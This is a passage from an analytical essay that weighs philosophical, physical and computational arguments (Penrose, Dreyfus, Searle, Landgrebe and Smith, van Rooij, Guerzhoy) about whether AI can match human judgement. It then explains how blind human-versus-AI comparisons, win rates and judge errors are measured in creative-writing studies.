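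Such results don't depend on an expert guiding the model. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture that leading mathematicians could not. The proof used a method no human had thought of.

These proofs are strong evidence about software's performance. People were supposed to need insight where routine calculation fails, but software has now produced results that people had sought for decades without success. If Claude lacks some human form of understanding, these proofs did not require it.

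However, the proofs do not refute the logical argument. Lucas claimed that every consistent machine has *some* true statement it cannot prove, and a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without contradicting him. The Lean proof shows that the hypothesis can be derived by formal rules, so it is not the kind of statement Lucas meant. Penrose could also say that Claude found the proof without understanding it.

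The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and this one does not. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But the proof's length is poor evidence that AI cannot explain its results. Alpöge later admitted that he made it long partly because he found big numbers funny (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also expected most of it to be unnecessary. Explaining why a theorem is true is partly subjective, because mathematicians have to judge whether the explanation is illuminating. AI could be worse at giving such explanations than at finding proofs.

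Another kind of mathematical creativity is inventing the concepts needed to state a problem. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Turing, who arrived at his machine by describing what a human clerk does when calculating by rule. Whether language models can turn their own practice into mathematics in this way is an open question. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predict it better than other models can, but only on simple tasks like those they were trained on.

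### Quantum processes

Penrose concluded that human understanding is not computational, then looked for physics that might explain it. He does not rely on the brain's smoothly varying voltages, because he thinks a computer can probably approximate them closely enough. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not help him either, because a conventional computer can simulate it, though often very slowly. Even a quantum computer cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

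Penrose bases his proposal on a gap in quantum theory. Between measurements, a quantum system evolves smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation and can be in a combination of several states. When somebody measures it, they find only one of those states. Penrose considers these two descriptions inconsistent, and suspects that an undiscovered law governs the change from several states to one. He proposes that this law is uncomputable and that the brain uses it. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the brain does this in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In a review for Times Higher Education, Penrose allowed that it might take "an unreasonable boldness" to accept that quantum physics needs such a revolution.

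Software would fall short in the way Penrose suggests only if the undiscovered law exists and is uncomputable, microtubules keep their quantum states intact long enough to have an effect, and that effect changes what neurons do.

Critics have focused on how long the quantum states could last. Contact with warm surroundings destroys such states, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would happen in the brain within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neurons take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds to act, at least ten billion times longer. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not modelled the process they proposed. Using their own assumptions, they calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least ten times too short, and suggested that structures inside the cell might shield the microtubules for longer.

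Recent experiments give more reason to study microtubules but don't confirm the theory. In 2024 a group led by Michael Wiest gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that the anaesthetic acts partly through microtubules, but it could do so by ordinary chemistry. Other researchers reported that year a collective quantum effect in how microtubules emit ultraviolet light. Neither experiment showed a quantum state controlling a neuron or tested for uncomputable physics.

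The proposal also does not explain how quantum processes in microtubules would affect behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Stanley Klein, who noted in 1995 that Penrose accepts that neurons fire in the ordinary, non-quantum way. Penrose says that microtubules could alter the strength of synapses, but Klein found no account of a change that only quantum processes could make.

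Without the argument from Gödel's theorem, there is little reason to expect uncomputable physics in the brain, although a discovery in physics could provide one. If such physics were found, Penrose would expect it to affect performance as well as experience, because he thinks consciousness evolved for its usefulness. Chalmers's reply that engineers could use the same process would then apply, and Penrose largely agrees. He told the Oxford interviewer that somebody might build a conscious device from inanimate materials, but that it "would not be a computer" in today's sense.

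### Living bodies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people do not follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed an instructor taught, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting any rule. Adding more rules does not solve the problem, since each one needs another rule for when to apply it. This was a serious criticism of the AI research of the time, which tried to write down the rules of expert judgement by hand.

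Turing considered a similar objection in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". An expert may have no rules of conduct she can state, but her nerves and muscles still obey laws of behaviour, and a program can simulate a system that obeys such laws.

Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but much of his objection does not apply to today's networks, which learn from examples or practice instead. Nobody gave AlphaGo rules for recognising a promising move, or gave a language model rules for writing a plausible apology.

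Dreyfus's later, harder objection was that a network that learns from examples might pick a pattern that no person would, because any set of examples fits many patterns. He thought a network could generalise as people do only if it had human needs, emotions and a vulnerable body. Training on human writing partly answers this objection, because the writing records how people with bodies describe things, what they compare and what they leave out. Such training helps less in situations that few people have written about, where a model is most likely to generalise strangely.

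Johannes Jaeger and colleagues made a related argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). An algorithm works on a problem somebody has already defined, with a fixed set of things to take into account. An organism faces a world in which almost anything could matter, and has to work out what does before it can define a problem. They trace this ability to the fact that organisms continually build and repair themselves. A bacterium that fails to find sugar will die, so sugar matters to it, whereas nothing is at stake for a program. They conclude that deciding what is relevant is not a computation.

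This argument concerns performance, because much of good judgement is noticing what matters. After a funeral, a writer may realise that her story should be about the quarrel over the sandwiches rather than the eulogy. A language model asked for a story about a funeral may also choose the sandwiches, since good stories are full of such details. So models can select what is relevant to a task, at least when people have written about similar tasks. But a person gave the model its subject, and the training data reflects what mattered to the people who produced it.

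It is less clear whether a program could keep finding new things worth writing about or investigating without people to decide what matters. Jaeger and colleagues explain where living things get their concerns, but that does not show a program could never acquire a good substitute. For example, an evolutionary simulation can contain creatures that must find food or disappear. Critics will say that the programmer chose what counts as food, defenders will reply that natural selection did much the same for bacteria, and neither side has an experiment that settles the dispute.

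A body may also matter because its chemistry is part of how the brain works. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a silicon chip could not simply replace a neuron, because it would have to respond to many chemicals in ways that depend on the neuron's history and keep changing its connections. This makes emulation harder, but the argument does not identify anything that a sufficiently detailed simulation would have to leave out.

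### Consciousness and lived experience

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room, receiving questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he has a program, written in English, that tells him which symbols to send back. His replies are good enough that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he could run this one by hand without understanding any Chinese.

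The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the whole program and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but Searle grants from the start that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If one of the questions asked for a short story, the room would produce a good one. His argument therefore does not count against the ten-year claim, or against the replicability claim when that is a claim about behaviour.

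Searle also argued that a computer simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. The comparison may be fair for pain, but it does not work for writing, because a poem by a simulated poet is an actual poem that people can read and judge like any other.

More recent biological views tie consciousness closely to life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose position Campero and colleagues summarise, thinks consciousness may depend on the body's constant work of keeping itself alive, at every level from the whole organism down to the single cell. A computer's software can be separated from its hardware, but Seth thinks a living creature may have no such division. If he is right, even a very capable AI might feel nothing. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, takes the opposite view, that consciousness depends on how a system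 is organised and could exist in any material. Fitz proposes to test this with simulated networks that communicate with one another.

Integrated information theory, one of the best-known theories of consciousness, implies that systems can behave identically but differ in how conscious they are. It measures consciousness by how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small networks that each count eight signals and then give the same output. The theory assigns them different amounts of consciousness because they are wired differently. Some of its supporters say that ordinary computers could never be conscious, whatever program they run. The theory also implies that a network whose signals only travel forwards has no consciousness, but such a network can in principle produce the same behaviour as a conscious one. So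 on this theory, an unconscious machine could write whatever a conscious person could, though it might have to be impractically large.

A lack of experience would limit software's performance only if experience improved people's work in a way that nothing else could. Penrose thinks it does, as does Mastroianni, who describes a computer that can read the cookbook but not taste the meal. Somebody certainly has to have felt grief for good writing about grief to exist, but it need not be the writer. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895), yet his account of a soldier's fear convinced many readers that he had fought. He drew on what other people had said and written.

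Crane did know what fear was like, though, and said he had learned about the rage of conflict on the football field. A language model has only other people's accounts. Those accounts record a lot, including which details grieving people notice, what they regret and which attempts at comfort annoy them. A reader responds to the words on the page, so a model that has learned these patterns well enough could write a moving scene without feeling anything.

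The accounts are also incomplete, because people seldom write down what seems too obvious, too shameful or too hard to put into words. A novelist can reject a sentence about grief because it doesn't match her own memory, but a model can only check it against what others have written or how readers respond. A model giving advice has the same problem. Someone who has cared for a dying parent may know that the person asking about hospice costs wants permission to stop treatment. A model can learn this if enough carers have described it or enough people have told it when its answers missed the point.

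## Whether a working model of human judgement can be obtained

Some critics accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system but deny that anyone will ever obtain a program that does what it does. This objection does little to weaken the claim that human cognition can be replicated in software, since such a program could exist even if nobody ever finds it. But it threatens the ten-year claim, because someone would have to find the program by 2036 to use it for tasks such as writing novels.

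Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the broadest argument of this kind, defending the thesis of their earlier book. They argue that a computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody has an adequate model of that system. They hold that nobody can obtain one for a complex system, meaning one that never settles into equilibrium, evolves over time and behaves differently in different contexts. Because people and their surroundings are complex systems, they conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as generally intelligent as a human being, is impossible.

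### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The argument relies on the mathematical distinction between ergodic and non-ergodic processes. A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Formally, the system's possible states cannot be split into regions of nonzero probability that it never crosses between. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, every particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one particle shows what they all do. In a non-ergodic process, what happens depends on where the process started and what has happened since, so one history can be a poor guide to the others.

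They illustrate the difference with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth across a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a typical player loses about as often as she wins, and one win and one loss multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

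Suppose four players start with £100 each and get the four possible results of two rounds, finishing with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150 because a few players win enormous amounts, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence.

### From shifting data to failed learning

Developers use a trained network's average error on a set of examples to estimate its average error on new cases. The estimate is sound if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to turn up as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never meets this condition, because it is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that the examples did not include. For instance, a model trained on advice-column letters from before 2020 would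 have had no examples of people asking whether to hold a wedding during a lockdown. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past behaviour is adequate, and that excellent results in training do not guarantee accuracy on future cases.

However, a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to learn. Anyone who watches Peters's gamble for a while can work out the two multipliers and the odds, and then calculate how the players' fortunes will spread. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But if so, the obstacle to learning is the lack of recurring patterns rather than non-ergodicity, and human behaviour has plenty of patterns. For example, people cancelled weddings, worried about frail relatives and quarrelled over deposits long before 2020.

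The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that learning must fail. Like the first human columnist to receive such a letter, a model has no guarantee of answering the lockdown letter well, but it might do so by drawing on those older letters. The mathematics does not determine whether it will.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. Six weeks after the date on their paper, Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is a counterexample, because nobody had written one for the model to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics follows strict rules and so is not the kind of system they mean. That would preserve their view of conversation and fiction, but it would concede that training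 on old material can produce something new and valuable.

### Their answers to the argument from physics

The usual reply to critics of this kind is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physics. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers.

They note that the physical Church–Turing thesis is unproven. They also say that modern physics supplies only very incomplete models of nature, most of them suited to artificial or idealised settings. The thesis may still be true, and their position does not require it to be false.

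Their main answer is that, even if the laws of physics are computable, simulating a brain would require specifying the forces and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but the emulation argument requires only approximate behaviour, and language models do not start from a brain.

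Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through a non-ergodic process and would not predict an open environment. This seems to concede what they set out to deny. An exact simulation of a good novelist, given the same news and conversation, would write as well as she does, even though neither can predict an open environment.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject an argument from the mathematics of neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. Some people infer that a network could therefore represent intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training on finite data will find the right connection strengths, and that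 it assumes a fixed function, while in human life the function keeps changing. They are right that a network may be able to represent a skill without being able to learn it.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport (2023), who works at the same university as Smith, answered the book version of this argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He notes that the claim that we "cannot" model complex systems may mean that no known mathematical method can do it, or that no such method could ever exist. Rapaport says the book asserts the stronger claim but supports only the weaker one. The book compares its thesis to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will stop, but it offers no comparable proof. It cites famous physicists' doubts about a revolution in mathematics that would supply such a method.

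Rapaport's other objection is that AI does not need a perfect model. A balloonist can fly without knowing where each atom of gas is, and would find that information distracting. Models are useful because they leave things out, and people also act on partial models of the world. The book complains that a machine might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun. Rapaport replies that people under pressure do both. Human ability varies, and a machine only has to perform within the human range.

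Matching humans on subjective tasks, in particular, does not require a theory that predicts what a human author would have written or how a given reader will react. If readers like one in five of a professional's stories, a program reaches parity when they like one in five of the program's. But its failures must also be tolerable. An adviser that is usually as good as a human but occasionally tells a frightened person something absurd may not be an acceptable substitute, even if its average rating is the same.

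Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper does not mention Rapaport, but it contains a likely answer to him. They define intelligence as the human brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". On this view, people would not be working from a partial model learned from a sample, as a machine does, and pointing to human error would miss this difference. They also think that much of human intelligence is practical skill that operates below consciousness, for which no training data could ever exist.

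Human brains seem to come to new situations prepared. A columnist who has never experienced a lockdown has still spent decades dealing with disappointed people, and has a nervous system that evolved among them. A machine may well lack some of that preparation, plausibly including practical skill. How much of it the machine can get from text, human feedback and other sources will differ from task to task.

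### The intractability theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer the kind of proof that Rapaport found missing. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they agree that a suitable program exists. They claim to prove that finding it by learning from human behaviour is *intractable*. A problem is intractable when no method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the work doubles with every item added, for example, 100 items take about 10³⁰ steps. As with most results of this kind, the proof relies on assumptions about hard problems that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

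The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in much better conditions than any real one:

- Her data consist of situations paired with things people might do in them, with no errors and no bias in the sampling.
- She can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves as people do exists, runs quickly and fits in her computer's memory.
- She does not have to succeed every time, and her program only has to do slightly better than chance.

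"Better than chance" has an exact meaning here. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a situation and 10 of them are things a person might do. A program that picks at random will choose a human response 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. In symbols, if *s* is a situation, *A*(*s*) the program's response, *B* the set of all responses and *B*ₛ the human ones, she needs

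Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* measures how complex the situations are and the margin ε(*n*) is at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large.

The proof connects her task to the Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. A solver receives examples, each a string of ones and zeros labelled with a single digit. The solver knows that either some small, fast program predicts the label perfectly or no small program predicts it better than chance, and has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

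Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met her low standard. Somebody could feed it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, then run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. They could infer that a perfect program exists if any of these programs beat chance, and that none exists otherwise. The learning method would then solve a puzzle that no fast method can solve, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists.

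They conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only because people have not tested it hard enough. They extend the result to single abilities such as language and reasoning, arguing that each must cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build and assemble the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

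### The missing structure in the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in the step that substitutes the puzzle's examples for human behaviour. The argument supposes that a method can learn from what people do, then applies that method to the puzzle, whose data can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on the puzzle, in which case there would be no contradiction.

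The proof works if Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from *any* such data. But then it shows only that some simple rules are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour follows such rules.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images used to test software. The proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also show that no program can learn the trivial task of separating dark images from bright ones.

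ImageNet was learnable because photographs have structure (edges form shapes, and shapes form objects) and because the 2012 network's design suited that structure. Researchers call such a built-in leaning towards certain patterns an inductive bias. Human behaviour also has structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and letters of condolence mention the dead. Guerzhoy says a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", a mathematical description of human behaviour, and an argument that no learning method has a bias suited to that behaviour. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

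Language models also pose a problem for the theorem's broader interpretation. If the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the word a person writes next, these models beat chance by a very wide margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that this is a small part of what people do. They could also reply that a model will still be wrong in an enormous number of unusual situations, but Dr Ingenia's standard weights situations by how often they arise, so a program can meet it despite those failures.

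Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an objection from evolution. If people are physical, a physical process on Earth produced creatures capable of human language. If producing them is an intractable problem, either the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong or something almost impossibly unlikely happened. A critic could accept that this was luck, since only planets where it happened have anyone to discuss it. Evolution also took billions of years, so its success does not show that it can be done quickly. Guerzhoy's criticism of the theorem has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof.

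### Inferring a program from its behaviour

Turing noted in 1950 that a simple program can be very hard to work out from its output alone. He had written one for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Collecting every reply at two seconds each would have taken more than 600 million years.

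Turing was defending the idea that people follow laws of behaviour. Some said that no such laws existed because nobody had found them, and his program showed that a system can follow exact rules that observers cannot discover. But his program also supports doubts that we can find the brain's program, because it shows that even if a program exists and is small, it may be impossible to recover from examples.

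How far this applies to people depends on whether their behaviour resembles the Manchester program's replies. Guerzhoy gives cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output, as an example of something unlearnable. Changing one digit of the input changes the whole output, so earlier cases don't help predict the next. Human judgement is more regular. An editor who cuts three adverbs from one page will probably cut some from the next, and an apprentice can learn from watching her.

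Explaining the mind is harder than matching it. A 2021 paper by Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij showed that inferring which mental processes produce a person's behaviour is intractable, and in some versions uncomputable, even with complete and error-free observations, according to Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025). Herzog, Doerig and Sachse argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (2023) that complexity could, under certain conditions, prevent anyone from explaining the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical.

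Human judgement is difficult to model partly because many different programs produce the same behaviour. There are dozens of methods for sorting a list, for example, and the sorted list does not show which one a person used. This is an obstacle for a scientist, who has to find the one correct program, but it may help an engineer, who can use any program that produces the behaviour.

### What it would take to rule out parity on a task

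Guerzhoy classifies sceptical arguments about language models by what each would have to prove. A sceptic might hold that no program could do the task, that any program would take too long, that the skill could not be learned from a feasible amount of data, that these networks cannot represent the skill, or that the task is not a computation at all. He finds that a surprising number of the arguments depend on whether the skill can be learned from the available data, which is also the real dispute in both cases above.

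To rule out AI matching human authors at short stories, a critic would have to say what counts as success, such as a panel of regular readers liking a program's stories as much as those of published authors. The critic would also have to show that whatever makes those readers like a story cannot be learned from existing fiction and readers' reactions to it. Changes in taste would support the critic's case only if they were too fast or unpredictable for a model to follow but not for human authors, because developers can retrain a model on newer books or give it recent reviews to read.

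The argument from shifting data is more plausible where good judgement concerns the distant future and feedback is scarce. One example is choosing which of ten research proposals will seem important in twenty years. By the time the outcome is known, the field has changed, and the old examples may mislead. Developers would also have to find a way to train a program for this task without checkable rewards. But scientists who make these choices learn from the same short and outdated record, and nobody can say that a program will do worse without first measuring how well the scientists do.

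## How performance is measured when there is no right answer

When a task has no answer key, researchers usually ask people to choose between two pieces of work without telling them who or what made either one. The share of these blind comparisons that AI wins is its win rate. The way researchers set up the comparisons and count the votes can change this rate a great deal, so a 50% win rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI matches humans.

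### Running a blind comparison

Researchers first choose which people to compare the AI with. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The study tests whether AI matches skilled writers, not whether it matches the award-winning authors whose styles both were imitating.

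The writers and the models also need the same brief, because otherwise readers may prefer a story for its plot rather than its writing. Each writer and each model received 20 passages by a famous author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen, and wrote up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 per piece and had no time limit.

Hiding authorship takes more than removing names. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) also had to delete chatbot remarks such as "Here is the rewritten version". Researchers also shuffle which piece appears on the left, because some judges favour the piece on one side.

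The judges in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

In studies that allow ties, the way ties are counted can decide the result. Suppose AI wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 30 and loses 35. Its win rate is 35% if only outright wins count, 50% if a tie counts as half a win, and 65% if a tie counts as a success. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI's work, uses the last rule.

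A draw does not always mean two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two unnamed models' answers. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws, and draws were more common when the question was very easy or had an objective answer. Ratings that ignored draws predicted later votes slightly better than ratings that counted them.

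The last step is the margin of error. For a win rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 400 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points. With 40 comparisons it is about ±15, so a measured win rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. A small study that finds no difference between AI and humans therefore hasn't shown that they perform equally well.

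The formula also assumes that every choice is independent, but one reader's choices may all reflect the same taste, such as a dislike of adverbs. If 40 readers make ten choices each, and choices by the same reader correlate at just 0.1, the 400 choices give only as much information as about 210 independent ones, and the margin grows to about ±7 percentage points. Chakrabarty and colleagues accounted for this correlation in their margins. The number of works also matters. One part of their study collected 4,320 judgements of just 30 AI excerpts, and adding readers would not have shown how well the models write on other occasions.

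### Ranking many competitors

With dozens of models or writers, researchers can rarely compare every pair. The Bradley–Terry model estimates a ranking from the comparisons they do have:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B, and e is about 2.718. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. A wins 50% of the time if the strengths are equal, 73% if it is ahead by 1, and 88% if it is ahead by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every strength changes none of these percentages, and a competitor's strength can be interpreted only by comparing it with the others'.

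*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) gives an equivalent version in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of two strengths. If A beats B three times for each loss, and B does the same against C, the model predicts that A will beat C nine times for each loss, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

That prediction assumes all the judges are measuring the same kind of quality. If half want jokes and half want plot, a single ranking may reflect neither group's preferences. Developers also use the formula to train reward models, which predict what people will prefer.

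### How mistakes hide a gap

Judges get tired, skim and miss jokes, and these errors can make the gap between AI and humans look smaller than it is. Suppose AI's piece is better than the human's in 20% of pairs, and judges pick the better piece 70% of the time. AI wins when its piece is better and the judge notices (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), and when its piece is worse and the judge gets it wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24). Its observed win rate is therefore 38%, which is 12 points below parity instead of 30.

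Asking more people about each pair helps with this problem. If five judges vote independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and the observed rate falls to 30%. Comparing more pairs reduces the margin of error, but even 10,000 pairs would still give about 38%.

Judge agreement (how often two judges give the same verdict) shows roughly how serious the problem is. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, counting those where both are right and those where both are wrong. The table assumes that judges make mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard.

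| How often two judges agree | How often each picks the better piece | What a true win rate of 20% looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 71% | 82% | 31% |
| 58% | 70% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real panels fall in the middle of this range. The professionals in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues agreed 71% of the time, and the experts who compared AI-written research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) 58% of the time. When Chakrabarty and colleagues first asked which excerpt was better written, agreement was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

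*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a way to correct the distortion. In the example, AI would win 30% of the time if it were always worse and 70% if it were always better. The observed 38% is a fifth of the way from 30% to 70%, so the true rate is 20%. But the correction also widens the margin of error, from about ±5 points to ±12 with 400 comparisons, and it can put the wrong model ahead if the judge is more accurate about one model than another.

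The correction also assumes that one piece is "truly better", which is reasonable when a report has a wrong total. For a poem, "truly better" can only mean something like the choice most readers would make after reading carefully. If readers disagree because they want different things, 38% of them really do prefer AI's poem, and correcting the figure would show a gap that doesn't exist. Asking the same people again a month later would help to distinguish carelessness from differences in taste, since careless verdicts change more than tastes do.

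### Expert and lay readers

Studies of AI writing often reach opposite conclusions, partly because they ask different readers. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in mood. They then trained a small model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and grouped the readers by the features that most influenced the predictions.

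Two groups emerged, one mostly lay readers and the other mostly experts, although the grouping used no information about expertise. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to themes, rhythm and shifts in emotional tone.

Business students preferred AI's stories 57.6% of the time and literature students 23%. In two collections rated by critics and other literary professionals, the figures were 13.1% and 2.2%. These percentages overstate the effect of expertise, because the human-written stories differed too. The business students compared a small language model's stories with those of average writers, while the professionals who preferred AI's stories 2.2% of the time compared them with stories from *The New Yorker*.

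Chakrabarty and colleagues offer a fairer test, because trained writers and general readers judged the same pairs of excerpts. When the models had only the written brief, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, but the general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written. So whether AI matches human work can depend on who is judging. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI excerpts.

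Lay ratings can differ from expert ratings for reasons other than noise. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined 1,600 news summaries rated by three experts and five paid online workers. The workers were fairly consistent, with each worker's scores correlating at about 0.62 with those of the other workers, but the two groups' average scores were almost unrelated. The workers' scores depended partly on which article a summary described and hardly at all on which system wrote it, so they did not show which system wrote better summaries. The two groups also followed different procedures, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

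### Short pieces and long ones

Most blind comparisons use short texts because few volunteers will read two novels to compare them. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose excerpts of up to 450 words because that length isolates voice and style. They also said that the models of the time could not control plot, theme and quality over thousands of words.

Short excerpts can therefore hide faults that would spoil a book. If a model contradicts itself once every 5,000 words, fewer than one excerpt in ten will contain the error, but a novel of 100,000 words will contain about twenty. A simile that seems fresh in one excerpt becomes tiresome when the model repeats it throughout a novel. Winning on short excerpts is evidence that a model can write good sentences and scenes, which a novelist needs to do, but it is weak evidence that the model could write a novel.

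### The effect of an "AI" label

People rate the same work lower when they believe AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, tested this in 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling people that AI was involved lowered their ratings of identical writing by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in more human terms or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty.

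*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of the label on ratings among 254 readers of two very short stories. Average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, a drop of about 4%. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so its results do not contradict the larger study. The label did change readers' estimates of how long the story took to write, from about two and a half hours with a human label to six minutes with an AI label.

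Labels saying who wrote a text can reverse a close result. Haverals and Martin tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They asked 556 people whether Queneau's version or one by the model GPT-4 better fitted a given style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

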